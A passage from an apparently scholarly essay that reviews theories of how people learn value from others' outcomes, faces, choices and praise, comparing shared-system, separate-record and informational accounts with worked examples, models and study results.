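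There is also evidence from animals. *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* reports that a reward to a partner can undo blocking, so that a rat learns about a new cue it would otherwise have ignored. The partner's reward could have this effect by producing a prediction error in the observing rat's own value system, or simply by drawing that rat's attention to the new cue.

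### When a face can stand in for a coin

If the observer can't see the partner's outcome, the hypothesis needs a further assumption. Lowe and colleagues suggest it "may be possible" that the partner's expressions correspond to affective states that are "isomorphic" to the observer's own, meaning that the two people's states match one to one. The face the partner makes when he expects a reward would then correspond to the state the observer is in when she expects one.

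The assumption can fail in two ways. The partner's face may not show what he feels, as when he smiles politely at a present he dislikes. Or his face may show what he feels, but his tastes differ from hers. If he loves olives and she can't stand them, she will learn from his delight at a bowl of olives to look forward to something she won't enjoy. Coins are a safe choice for an experiment because nearly everyone likes them. The assumption is also fairly safe when two people carry a table together, since both want to get it through the door undamaged.

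A single value system also has to tell the two people apart. A later paper by Lowe and his co-authors, *Bridging Connectionism and Relational Cognition*, shows a larger network with a duplicate pair of affective units for emotions that the observer sees in someone else. Mirror neurons would then let the observer experience those emotions too. The paper also discusses the need to distinguish one's own frustration from another person's. This seems to be a small step away from the 2016 network, in which social inputs went straight into the observer's own value estimates.

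### Catching a feeling or imagining a situation

Lowe and colleagues (2021) propose two ways a partner's experience could reach the observer's value system. In emotional contagion, seeing his expression automatically makes her feel something similar. In deliberate perspective-taking, which they call cognitive empathy, she imagines herself in his place. Both would use the value system she trained on her own rewards in the first stage, so the theory predicts the same choices in the third stage with either one.

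Contagion and perspective-taking should depend on different information. Contagion requires the observer to see or hear her partner's expression, but she needs to understand very little of what he is doing. Perspective-taking requires her to understand his situation, but it could work even if he showed no reaction, provided she could see what he won.

Contagion can also begin before any outcome. If his face falls as they approach the doorframe, she may come to share his expectation, which makes her ready for a similar set of actions. Lowe and colleagues point out that this could let her correct course before the table hits anything.

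Perspective-taking fits less easily into a minimal account of joint action, because imagining oneself in another's place is one of the demanding abilities that minimal accounts try to do without. The theory also gives less detail about how it would work. *Vicarious Value Learning and Inference in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2019) treats learned affective value as a quick, associative "system 1" process, and offers only initial ideas for a slower "system 2" process that would reason about who feels what toward whom. The 2021 paper suggests distinguishing contagion from perspective-taking in an experiment by asking participants afterwards whether they had shared the partner's emotions or his goals.

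### Rivals, and the missing first stage

Lowe and colleagues distinguish three situations in which one person might observe another's outcomes. In a collaborative situation, the partner's reward also benefits the observer. In a vicarious one, it makes no difference to her. In a competitive one, their interests conflict and she has to compare his outcomes with her own. Lowe and colleagues think their mechanism suits the first two, where she has little need to track whose outcome is whose.

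Competition causes difficulties for a shared value system. If a rival's win at cards counted as a reward in the observer's network, she would learn to look forward to losing. People in competition also seem to judge their own results relative to those of others, as Burnside and Ullsperger (2020) describe in *Social comparison impacts stimulus evaluation in a competitive social learning task*. A network that only adds a partner's rewards to the observer's own experience makes no such comparison.

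Lowe and colleagues answer that people process social input before they value it, so someone who knows she is facing a rival can treat his smile differently from a teammate's. But their paper does not model this stage, which must recognise the expression, work out whether the other person is a partner or a rival, and perhaps treat a good outcome for him as a bad one for her. Unless the theory limits what this stage can do, the shared-system view could be made to fit many results that look like evidence for separate systems. Lowe and colleagues add that the brain might rely more on shared or separate circuits depending on the interaction. That may well be true, but it makes the shared-system view harder to test.

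The model also covers only rewards and their omission, not pain or punishment. It applies when the partner's face falls at the gate because he expects to be disappointed, but not when he winces because the gate always catches his knuckles. The simplest extension would add a mirror image of the reward network for punishments, but Lowe and colleagues note that many neuroscientists doubt the brain works that way.

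### Testing it without a joint action

A social transfer experiment is not a joint action, because the participant watches and then chooses alone. Lowe and colleagues argue that a controlled procedure makes it easier to isolate a mechanism that people may use in less controlled settings. They also suggest ways to bring the experiment closer to real interaction. Participants could alternate between watching and choosing from trial to trial, or do both at once, as Overmier and Lawry had shown to be possible in experiments on individual learners. Researchers could also use the network to control a virtual agent in a continuous task without turns.

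Even a clear transfer would not show whether the participant shared the partner's pleasure or only used his face as a signal that a reward was due. Lowe and colleagues recognise that experimenters have to check whether participants treat the stimuli as social at all.

In their 2016 paper, Lowe and colleagues neither ran these experiments nor simulated the social network. They left the learning rates and other settings unspecified in the appendix because, they explain, the social model is a hypothesis still "to be evaluated". The first data came in 2020, when Gander, Rittmo and colleagues published *A social differential outcomes learning task*, which reports two experiments in which people learned by observing someone else's outcomes.

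## Separate records of one's own and a partner's values

Someone who can't stand olives can still learn that her partner loves them, and can order him some without wanting any herself. This is hard to explain with a single value system, but easy if she keeps two records, one of what olives are worth to her and one of what they are worth to him. In *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions*, Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012) modelled how an observer could build the second record and tested the model with functional MRI. Lowe and colleagues based the main rival to their own hypothesis on this model.

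### Predicting another person's gambles

Participants did two tasks. In one, they gambled for themselves. Each trial showed two abstract patterns with a number of points on each, and only one would pay out. One of the patterns paid out on 75 per cent of trials, which participants had to discover by playing. The points changed at random from trial to trial, so the less reliable pattern sometimes offered a large enough prize to be the better bet.

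In the other task, participants watched the gambles of someone they believed to be an earlier participant, and predicted which pattern he would choose. They then saw his choice and the pattern that had paid out. They earned a fixed reward for each correct prediction and nothing from his winnings. His choices actually came from a risk-neutral computer program that weighed the chance of winning against the size of the prize.

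To predict her partner well, a participant had to estimate what he had learned so far about the two patterns, although she had no stake in which one paid out.

### Learning from his outcomes and his choices

When people gamble for themselves, the value of pattern A in the model is the learned probability that it will pay out, p(A), multiplied by the points on it, R(A):

Q(A) = p(A) × R(A)

The points are shown on the screen, so people have to learn only the probability that a pattern is rewarded. They update their estimate after each trial with the rule p ← p + η(r − p), where r is 1 if the pattern was rewarded and 0 otherwise, and η is the learning rate. A sigmoid function, f, converts the difference between Q(A) and Q(B) into the probability of choosing A.

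When people predict someone else, they keep a second set of estimates for him, with the subscript O for "other":

Q_O(A) = p_O(A) × R_O(A)

q_O(A) = f(Q_O(A) − Q_O(B))

Here p_O(A) is the observer's estimate of the reward probability that he has learned, R_O(A) is the number of points A offers him, and q_O(A) is the probability that he will choose A. The value to her of predicting A is her fixed reward multiplied by q_O(A). If he does choose A, she corrects her estimate like this:

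p_O(A) ← p_O(A) + η_r · δ_O + η_a · σ_O

δ_O = r_O − p_O(A)

σ_O = (1 − q_O(A)) / K

The simulated reward prediction error, δ_O, is an ordinary reward prediction error that she computes on his behalf. The simulated action prediction error, σ_O, is large when he makes a choice she thought unlikely. K converts her surprise at his choice into the units of a reward probability, so she can add the two errors.

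Suppose she thinks that A pays out 60 per cent of the time, and that A offers him 40 points and B offers 50. She then values A at 24 points for him and B at 20, and gives him a 0.6 chance of choosing A. He chooses A, but B pays out. The reward error is −0.6, and with a learning rate of 0.2 it lowers her estimate for A by 0.12. The surprise at his choice is 0.4. If K is 2 and the second learning rate is also 0.2, this raises her estimate by 0.04, because someone who chooses A probably thinks well of it. Her estimate is now 0.52.

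### How well the model explains people's predictions

In their own gambles, most participants chose the reliable pattern more often than would have maximized their average winnings, and the model classed 23 of the 36 as risk-averse. When they predicted the other person's choices, they matched his risk-neutral behavior, and the model classed only 3 of them as risk-averse in these predictions.

A participant who treated the other person's wins as her own should have been equally cautious in both tasks. But perhaps people are less cautious when someone else's money is at stake. To test this, Suzuki and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 22 participants also had to predict the choices of a program that avoided risk. Their predictions for this program were more cautious and again matched its choices.

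The study's best behavioural evidence for separate records is that the same people valued similar gambles differently for themselves and for someone else. However, they earned money by predicting the other person. The experiment shows that people can keep separate records, but they may not do so when they gain nothing from it.

Suzuki and colleagues then compared four models of the predictions. In the simplest, the participant learns only which pattern earns her a reward, without simulating the other person. In the other three, she simulates him using the reward error, the action error or both. All three fitted better than the simplest model, and the one with both errors fitted best, predicting about 93 per cent of participants' responses. Each error also affected what participants did next, and the two effects seemed independent. A variant in which a surprising choice only biases the next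 prediction, without changing the estimate of his reward probability, fitted less well.

Participants learned from the other person's choices, which show what he currently believes about the patterns, as well as from his outcomes. These results count against a simple version of the idea that people understand others by running their own decision process on the others' behalf. If participants did only that, they would need to see only his outcomes, just as they learn from their own outcomes when they gamble for themselves.

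Learning from someone's choices doesn't always require a separate record, though. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* proposes that a demonstrator's action can serve as a kind of reward that directly updates the learner's own values. On that account, a woman who sees her partner choose olives would value olives more herself.

### Why both sides cite the brain scans

The simulated reward error correlated with activity only in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Activity there also correlated with participants' own reward prediction errors when they gambled for themselves and, in both tasks, with the reward probability of the option they were choosing. To check the overlap, Suzuki and colleagues used each of these four signals in turn to define a region, and each time they found the other three signals there.

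Lowe and colleagues cite this overlap as support for the shared-system view. In *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, Morishita and Suzuki (2026) also favour a shared representation. They cite a meta-analysis that found reward errors in this area whether the reward went to oneself or to someone else.

The simulated action error correlated with activity in other areas, including the dorsomedial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in the upper part of the frontal lobe, and the region around the temporoparietal junction. Ruff and Fehr count this as support for the separate-system view because it suggests that learning about others involves additional prediction errors in different areas.

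In both cases, participants with a stronger brain response to an error tended to learn faster from it, according to the model. The correlations were modest, between 0.29 and 0.36.

I would not put much weight on either side's reading.

The overlap shows that one area helps track rewards for both people, but Lowe and colleagues' hypothesis also requires the partner's win to act as a reward for the observer. Participants had no stake in the partner's winnings, and their ventral striatum responded to their own reward errors but not to his. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial area may be involved when people learn from another person's outcomes, rather than when they enjoy those outcomes vicariously.

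The action error is equally hard to interpret. People who gamble for themselves don't have to predict their own choices, so the first task had no comparable signal. Suzuki and colleagues also mention non-social studies with similar findings in these areas, so the areas may respond to many kinds of surprise. Recordings from single neurons are more specific. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* describes neurons in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys that encode a partner's errors.

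Separate records do not require separate circuits. The model needs two sets of numbers, p and p_O, but the brain could correct both with the same circuit. The behavioural results support separate records, and would do so even if every signal in the study had come from the same brain area.

### A network with separate expectations for the partner

The rival network that Lowe and colleagues describe keeps separate magnitude and omission estimates for the observer and her partner, but computes prediction errors in the same way for both. The partner's estimates connect to their own expectancy nodes, sE1 for "he expects a coin" and sE2 for "he expects to miss out". The network learns about him only from his outcomes, so it leaves out the action error.

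The difference from the shared network becomes clear in the transfer experiment with the kettle:

| Stage | Shared network | Network with separate records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She works alone with the umbrella | E1 → left button | E1 → left button |
| 2. She watches him with the kettle | Kettle → E1 | Kettle → sE1 |
| 3. She works alone with the kettle | Kettle → E1 → left button | Kettle → sE1, with no link to a button |

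With separate records, she finishes the second stage knowing that the kettle signals something good for him. But in the first stage she learned to press the left button when she expected a coin herself. His expectation played no part in that training, so it can't prompt her to press the button now. She has to learn the right response by trial and error.

### One more link would restore the transfer

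Lowe and colleagues concede that this prediction depends on how the network is wired. If the partner's value estimates also fed into the observer's own, the kettle would activate both sE1 and E1, and E1 would prompt the left button. They add that such a network might be closer to the model of Suzuki and colleagues, in which the estimates for the other person influence the observer's behaviour because she uses them to choose her prediction.

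They object that the extra link makes the partner's record redundant unless the observer also uses that record to simulate the partner's actions. But people often have to predict what a partner will do, and the record is useful for that whether or not it also feeds into the observer's own values.

If people transfer what they learned from a partner, that is evidence against separate, unlinked records of their own and the partner's values. It doesn't show whether the records are linked or shared, because a linked network predicts the same choices as a shared one. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by also asking participants to predict the choices of a partner whose preferences differ from their own. Those predictions should be worse if participants use a single set of values, but not necessarily if they use two linked sets.

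### Do the two models assign the same values?

Lowe and colleagues argue that the values in their network are closely related to those in the model of Suzuki and colleagues. They compare these two formulas:

Q = pR

E1 ≈ R − (1 − p)

In the second formula, 1 − p is the probability that the reward will not come. When R is 1, both formulas give p. In general, the difference between them is:

Q − E1 = (1 − p)(1 − R)

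Q and E1 agree only when R is 1 or the reward is certain. For a reward of half a coin that comes half the time, Q is 0.25 but E1 is zero, as if the prospect were worthless. If the same reward comes only one time in five, E1 is negative.

The problem seems to lie in the printed formula and not in the network. Lowe and colleagues describe the omission estimate as a fraction of the reward's magnitude, and the learning rule from the individual model behaves that way. The estimate O settles at the average shortfall, which is R − pR, or R(1 − p). Subtracting this from the magnitude gives:

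R − R(1 − p) = pR

This equals Q for any size of reward.

| R | p | Q | E1 as printed | E1 with omission scaled by R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correction matters because Lowe and colleagues justify setting R to 1 by saying that the reward magnitude was constant in the prediction task. But only the participant's payment for a correct prediction was constant. The points offered to the other person changed on every trial, and participants had to take them into account.

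Even with the correction, the network could not do that task as it stands. It learns magnitudes from experience, so it would learn each pattern's average worth and would not use the points currently on the screen. The agreement also holds only before the sigmoid sorts stimuli into good and bad prospects. After sorting, a coin that comes half the time produces almost no "reward expected" signal, although its Q is 0.5.

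### When it pays to keep two records

Lowe and colleagues accept that separate records would be useful in competition, where people compare their own values and likely actions with a rival's. A card player who keeps a separate record of her opponent's expectation can learn to fold when he expects to win and to raise when she expects to win.

Separate expectancies also help partners with different jobs. Suppose a man and a woman are carrying a table downstairs, and he is at the bottom, taking most of the weight. When he expects trouble, she may do best to hold the table back, but when she expects trouble at her own end, she may need him to stop while she changes her grip. In a shared network, both situations activate the same expectancy and tend to prompt the same response. Separate expectancies can prompt different responses, but she first has to learn those responses by working with him.

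Separate records are also useful when partners have different tastes, and here the action error may matter most. If an observer starts by assuming that her partner likes what she likes, his choices can correct her. When RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where most of the team worked, announced the 2012 study, Hiroyuki Nakahara suggested that the action signal may become "quite important" for predicting people whose values differ from one's own. The study tested this in a limited way, because the people to be predicted differed only in their attitude to risk. The model also treated that attitude as fixed from the first trial, so it does not explain how an observer learns that her partner is cautious.

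When two strangers carry a table together, keeping a separate record of the partner's values may not be worth the effort. Each would have to learn the other's values from scratch, and would find them much the same as their own.

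## Social signals as information about what is valuable

Someone who sees her partner smile at the kettle might share his pleasure, or she might only note that the kettle is good for him. On the informational view, she might also take the smile as evidence that the kettle is good for her, because if a coin followed it for him, one will probably follow it for her. The best-developed argument for this view concerns praise. It starts from the odd things a learner would do if she simply tried to get as much praise as possible.

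### Collecting praise without finishing the job

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways a learner can interpret praise. She can treat it as reward feedback, which is something good, like food, that she should try to get more of. Or she can treat it as value feedback, a comment on what she has just done, meaning roughly "that was a good step", and use it to correct her estimate of what the action is worth.

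The difference matters when a task takes several steps. Suppose that a woman is training a dog to walk along a garden path to the door of the house, on a grid of nine tiles:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Path | Path | Door |
| Centre | Path | Flowers | Flowers |
| Bottom | Path (start) | Flowers | Flowers |

She scolds the dog (−0.5) whenever a step ends in the flowers or leads back along the path. She praises it (+0.5) for every other step, including a step out of the flowers onto the path. Training ends when the dog reaches the door.

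The correct route is up, up, right, right, which earns 2 points. But the dog can also go up, up, right, down, down, left. On that route it is praised four times and scolded twice, for a total of +1, and ends up back at the start. A dog that repeats this loop ten times before heading for the door collects 12 points instead of 2.

A moderately impatient dog would also prefer to circle. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, circling forever is worth 2.04 points and going straight to the door is worth 1.72. A dog that is impatient enough would prefer the door. At 50 per cent, for example, circling is worth 0.81 points and going straight to the door is worth 0.94.

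If the woman scolded harder, at −1 per scolding, the dog would earn nothing from the loop. But it would still earn +0.5 from a shorter loop around the four tiles at the top left, so she would have to notice and fix that one too. A general solution is to give every tile a score and reward the dog by the change in score at each step. Any loop then adds up to zero because it ends on the tile where it began. A computer program can do this easily, but Ho and colleagues argue that a person reacting in real time can't.

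A dog that treats praise as a comment on its steps doesn't have this problem. On each tile, it takes the step that has earned the best comment, which leads it up two tiles, then right two tiles to the door. It doesn't add the comments together, so it has no reason to go round again.

### How people train a virtual dog

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. The researchers asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a similar grid. Each person saw 24 single steps, supposedly by 24 different dogs, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The researchers coded the responses from −1 to +1 and added up each person's scores for the six steps of the loop.

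The average was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total. When asked, 92 per cent said that a dog would rather be scolded twice and then praised four times than get nothing at all, which suggests they did not think dogs are too short-sighted to exploit this.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days" of a game. The dog appeared to improve, and on the last day it walked the loop. It still earned +0.67 on average, although fewer people (24 of 37) gave a positive total. Rewards for correct steps also shrank over the days, as if some people were weaning the dog off them.

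These results are stronger evidence against the reward model than for the comment model. Of the 39 people in the first experiment, only one gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog, but only 17 clearly followed the comment model. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door, which neither model explains. The loop argument also works only against learners that look ahead, because a dog that wanted praise but considered only the next step would behave exactly like one that treated praise as a comment.

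The larger limitation is that both experiments study teachers. They show what people expect of a learner, and people could be wrong about how learners learn. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* has the same limitation, since it reports that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a painful one.

### When the praise stops

Whether a learner treats praise as a reward or as information shows mostly in what they do after the praise ends. For example, a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys, and she later shares them when he is absent. If his praise is a reward, the learning rule V ← V + α(r − V) treats each occasion without praise as a reward of zero, where V is the value of sharing, r is the reward and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, sharing four times without praise cuts the value from 1 to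 about 0.06. If his praise is information, his absence is not evidence that sharing has become a bad idea, so the value stays at 1.

Ho and colleagues describe two ways the daughter could respond to her father's praise. She could conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, even if she can't yet see how. Or she could come to like sharing for its own sake, which they call reward update. In the first case, sharing will eventually lose its value to her if no benefit appears, but in the second, its value doesn't depend on any further benefit.

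Children often keep up a behaviour after the rewards have ended. In a study by Cooke and colleagues, discussed in *Social is special*, children who had received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked were still eating more of it three months later than children who had only been offered it. In another study, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give away some of their winnings, and they behaved the same way two weeks later.

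This fits the informational view, but other explanations are possible. The stickers also had a lasting effect, though a sticker doesn't obviously convey an opinion about anything. The rewarded children may simply have eaten more of the vegetable and got used to the taste. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested the mechanisms they propose on praise and blame, and most of their evidence comes from studies of imitation.

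If learners treat praise and blame as information, they can learn more from each instance. Ho and colleagues imagine a toddler whose mother scolds him for climbing onto a chair. From the chair he could reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny object that she knows is a butcher's knife. If he asks himself why she is scolding him, he may realise that the counter and the shiny object are also off limits, although she mentioned neither.

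To learn from his mother's reactions, a child has to work out what she is thinking and which reactions are meant as feedback. People may laugh when someone breaks wind, but they are not usually encouraging him to do it again. Ho and colleagues suggest that these demands explain why animals rarely teach each other by reward and punishment, even though they readily learn from rewards. One of the few clear cases is the cowbird. A female flicks her wing at a song she likes, and the male then sings it more often. The explanation is plausible, but such teaching may also just be hard to observe in the wild. People who trained machines with praise had similar problems with loops and forgetting.

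### Working out what someone wants from what he chooses

A partner's choices can show what is valuable even when the partner gives no praise. In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) designed a task in which another player's choices were the only clue to what was valuable. Slot machines paid out green, red or blue tokens. Only one colour was worth anything at a time, and that colour changed occasionally without warning. On two thirds of the trials, participants watched a video of the other player, who always knew the valuable colour. On the remaining trials, they played for themselves.

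Participants saw the colour of the token he won but not whether it was worth anything, so they couldn't learn by treating his winnings as a vicarious reward.

One machine was unavailable on each trial. This allowed the researchers to separate two strategies, copying the player's choices (imitation) and inferring what he was after (emulation). Suppose the machines pay out tokens with these probabilities:

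| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

On the first trial C is unavailable, and the player chooses A over B. He must want green, because B is better for both red and blue. On the second trial A is unavailable, and he chooses C over B, which also makes sense if he wants green. The participant then chooses between A and C. She will pick C if she copies his latest choice, but A if she has worked out that green is valuable.

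Participants used both imitation and emulation, since the player's past actions and the colour his choices pointed to each helped to predict what they did. Charpentier and colleagues compared nine models of the participants' behaviour. The emulation part of the winning model holds a probability for each colour and revises it according to how well that colour explains the player's latest choice. The imitation part learns which actions he tends to take. A third part shifts control between the two, mainly according to how reliable the inference about colours currently is.

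To make that reliability vary, the researchers used some machines with less distinct odds (50, 30 and 20 per cent) and changed the valuable colour more often in some blocks of trials. The winning model predicted 76.5 per cent of choices by participants whose data had not been used to fit it, compared with 67.8 per cent for the simplest model that only inferred the colour. Its measure of reliability correlated with activity in the temporoparietal junction, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe) and the front of the cingulate cortex. The findings from the first 30 participants held up in a second group of 30, for which the researchers had registered their analyses in advance.

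This is strong evidence that people can learn what is valuable from a signal that is not a reward to anyone. But the task made the inference unusually safe, because participants knew that the player was well informed and that they should want the same tokens he did. A woman who watches her partner choose olives doesn't know whether he has tried the alternatives or whether she would like what he likes.

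(The word "emulation" can be confusing here. Morishita and Suzuki use it for learning from the rewards that others receive, which Charpentier and colleagues took care to exclude.)

### Expressions directed at things

People also react to things they are not choosing between. *The ABC of Social Learning* (Gruber, Bazhydai and colleagues, 2021) describes affective social learning, a framework that Fabrice Clément and Daniel Dukes developed to explain how people learn the value of objects, actions and events from the emotions others direct at them. One example is a young chimpanzee that watches how a dominant animal reacts before it crosses a dangerous road.

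The framework orders four processes from least to most deliberate. In emotional contagion, nobody intends to teach or learn anything. In affective observation, the learner watches someone who isn't trying to communicate with her react to a thing or to a third person. In social referencing, the learner looks to someone else for a reaction before she makes up her own mind. In natural pedagogy, the other person deliberately teaches her.

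Lowe and colleagues treat contagion as one way for a partner's feelings to enter the observer's own value system, so at that end of the scale, affective social learning is compatible with the shared-system view. Affective observation is closer to the informational view, because an observer who sees an angry face needs to notice what the anger is about but need not feel angry herself.

*Affective observation guides expectations about others' emotional reactions to unfamiliar action outcomes* (2025) tested whether people use one person's expression to predict how others will react to the same action. In the first experiment, 24 participants saw pictures of someone performing a familiar action (such as peeling potatoes) or a strange one (such as putting a stick in a balloon). A second person then looked angry or neutral about it. Finally, a third person performed the same action, and participants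 predicted how a fourth person would react. Since the third and fourth people were new, participants who expected anger again were presumably linking it to the action rather than to the person who first showed it.

| Action | Expected anger after an angry face | Expected anger after a neutral face |
|---|---|---|
| Strange | 77% | 43% |
| Familiar | 42% | 13% |

In the study's table, an angry face raised people's expectation of anger from new observers by 34 percentage points for strange actions and by 29 for familiar ones, and the difference between these effects was not significant. People seem to have given the face about the same weight in both cases, but they started out much more confident that nobody minds a familiar action such as peeling potatoes. Someone who treats an expression as evidence should behave this way, because she adds the evidence to what she already believes. This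 reading is simpler than the study's main conclusion, which is that people generalise anger to new observers only when the action is strange, because only then did they expect anger more than half the time.

Smiles had a less consistent effect. When strange and familiar actions were mixed, participants who had seen someone smile at a strange action expected another smile only 56 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. When all the actions were strange, the figure rose to 71 per cent, about the same as for anger (74 per cent). The study suggests that in the mixed version people took a smile to mean only that the action had gone well.

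The participants predicted other people's facial expressions and did not choose anything for themselves, so they may have learned that people dislike sticks in balloons without coming to share that dislike. They also may not have reasoned about anyone's mind. The study proposes that a simple association between the expression and the action could be enough.

### Wanting what other people want

Learning that something is useful differs from coming to want it. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Francesco Rigoli asks how people acquire ends, things they value for their own sake, as opposed to means. The children in Bandura's study who saw someone rewarded for attacking a doll may have learned only that hitting dolls brings rewards, which is a new means to an end they already had.

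One way to acquire an end is conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral stimulus becomes valuable because it has regularly come before a reward. Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a visual cue preceded sugar water, then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, so they apparently wanted the cue itself and not just the sugar.

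Conditioned reinforcement may also work vicariously. In a 1976 study by Arenson, children watched other children receive a visual cue followed by a reward. The observers later worked to get the cue, even though it no longer brought a reward. However, nobody has repeated the sickness test, or a milder equivalent, with observers, so the children may have wanted the cue only as a sign that a reward was coming.

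Rigoli proposes a second process, imitative incentive learning, in which a person infers what someone else wants and begins to want it too, even if no reward appears. His best evidence is a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged 3 to 5. At first, giving the children a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve their performance. The children then saw their peers receive discs, but couldn't see what the peers were doing to earn them. After that, the children performed better when they received discs themselves.

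The discs had never led to anything else in the children's experience, so Rigoli concludes that the children had come to value them for their own sake. But a child might still have guessed that the discs were useful for something because other children were getting them. Rigoli acknowledges that few studies have isolated this process.

The two processes can have opposite effects. Rigoli gives the example of a child who sees a classmate punished for stopping work on some maths exercises. Vicarious conditioned reinforcement makes stopping less attractive to the child. But the child may also infer that the classmate dislikes maths, and so begin to dislike it too.

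Imitative incentive learning is hard to place among the three views because it combines two of them. The observer first infers what another person wants from his behaviour, as in the informational view, and then comes to want it herself, as in the shared-system view. Ho and colleagues' reward update has the same two parts, so a social signal can change what someone finds rewarding without being a reward itself.

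### Learning from an expert without reading his mind

Inferring what someone wants takes effort, and the number of possible explanations for their behaviour grows quickly outside a laboratory. Two people carrying a table down a staircase, for example, have little time to infer each other's goals. This is a serious objection to the informational view if it requires such inference whenever people act together.

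Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, used simulations to find out how much a learner could pick up from an expert without trying to work out what the expert wanted or knew. The learners searched for rewards in a maze of 100 squares. Four squares held rewards worth 0, 25, 50 and 75, and each step without a reward carried a penalty of 1. Each learner had 20 attempts, and for the first 10 it could see an expert moving through the same maze.

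Some learners used decision biasing, which mixes the learner's own tendencies with a tendency to move toward the expert:

π = (1 − ω) · π_own + ω · π_social

Here π is the probability of each action, and ω sets how much the learner follows the expert. Others used value shaping, which adds a fixed bonus, κ, to the stored value Q of whatever action a the expert takes in square s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ

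The second rule comes from *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*. Keßler and colleagues gave each rule to two types of learner. A model-free learner stores only the values of actions. A model-based learner also builds a map of which squares lead where, and uses it to rehearse moves between steps.

While the expert was present, every social learner did better than the best solitary one. After the expert left, the model-free learner that had followed it did worse than a model-free learner that had been alone from the beginning. The follower had reached the rewards by following and had learned little about how to find them. The model-based follower and both types of value-shaping learner did well. The model-based social learners also ended up with maps closer to the expert's than a solitary learner's map was.

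The same follower failed again when the researchers swapped two of the rewards and when they moved the starting squares. The model-based learners recovered from the swap, and the one with value shaping did best.

Keßler and colleagues explain that the expert's behaviour leads the learner to useful places, where it learns for itself. The learner may gain knowledge on its own by following a well-chosen route, even when the expert seems to have passed that knowledge on.

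These results come from simulations, and Keßler and colleagues say the idea still needs to be tested in experiments with people. The expert also had exactly the same interests as the learner. A square worth 75 to one was worth 75 to the other, so following the expert never led the learner to something only the expert valued. When tastes differ, simple cues should mislead the learner, at least until it has tried the option itself. Inference may be worth the extra effort mainly in those cases.

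The simulations are evidence against the claim that useful social learning needs mind-reading, but they are weaker evidence against the informational view itself. Value shaping changes a stored value directly, much as value feedback does in Ho and colleagues' theory, except that the learner doesn't infer why the expert acted as he did.

### Where the three views part company

Like the shared-system view, the informational view can explain social transfer of control, and it can do so without assuming that the observer is pleased for her partner. If she concludes from his smile that the kettle leads to a coin, she will expect a coin when she sees the kettle, and that expectation can prompt her to press the left button.

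The view that social signals are information about value and the separate-system view both hold that an observer may need to know something about the particular person she is watching. Suzuki and colleagues' participants used the other person's surprising choices to correct their estimates of what that person had learned. Participants in the slot-machine task used choices in much the same way, but their aim was to learn what was valuable for themselves.

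The views make different predictions when a partner's pleasure doesn't match what the observer can expect to gain. The table gives each view in its simplest form, which for the separate-system view means that the two records are not linked.

| Situation | Shared system | Separate systems | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| He smiles at the kettle, and she then chooses alone | She favours the left button | She has no preference | She favours the left button if she thinks the kettle will pay her too |
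| He smiles at olives, which she knows only he likes | She looks forward to olives | She expects him to enjoy olives | She expects him to enjoy olives, and her own expectation stays the same |
| She can make him smile but would learn nothing from it | His smile is worth some effort | His smile is worth no effort | His smile is worth no effort |

Lowe and colleagues proposed to test the first situation, but it can't separate the shared-system view from the informational view. The second situation can separate them, unless the shared system has an earlier stage that filters out the tastes of people unlike the observer. Lowe and colleagues allow for such a stage when the other person is a rival, and extending it to the olives example would make the two views very hard to tell apart.

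The third situation tests most directly whether a smile is a reward, but a positive result would be easy to over-interpret. Most people like to be smiled at, and Ho and colleagues don't deny that praise is pleasant. They claim that people learn from it differently than they learn from food or money. A woman might go to some trouble to make her partner smile, but when they reach the doorway with the table, she might still treat his smile only as a sign that the table will fit.

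## Does learning from another's face carry over to one's own choices?

Lowe and colleagues proposed social transfer of control as a test of their hypothesis. Four years later, Jonathan Rittmo, Rickard Carlsson, Pierre Gander and Robert Lowe tried it on students at the University of Gothenburg, and reported two experiments in *Vicarious value learning* (2020). In one, participants saw what another player won but not which buttons the player pressed. In the other, participants saw only a player's face. Gander and colleagues published the data in a companion paper, and Lowe and colleagues described the method in 2021.

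### A screen in one experiment, a face in the other

Each participant went through the three stages of a transfer experiment four times, with new pictures each time. The second stage showed another player in two of the rounds and the outcomes without any player in the other two. One round of each kind used differential outcomes. The other was a control round, in which large and small prizes came at random, regardless of the picture.

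Every stage had 20 trials. In the first, participants learned which button to press for each of two pictures. The correct button earned a large prize for one picture and a small prize for the other, and mistakes cost money. In the second stage, participants watched four new pictures, five times each, without pressing any buttons. In the third, they chose buttons for those same four pictures. The researchers measured transfer by counting correct choices in the first five trials of the third stage, where guessing gives 2.5 on average.

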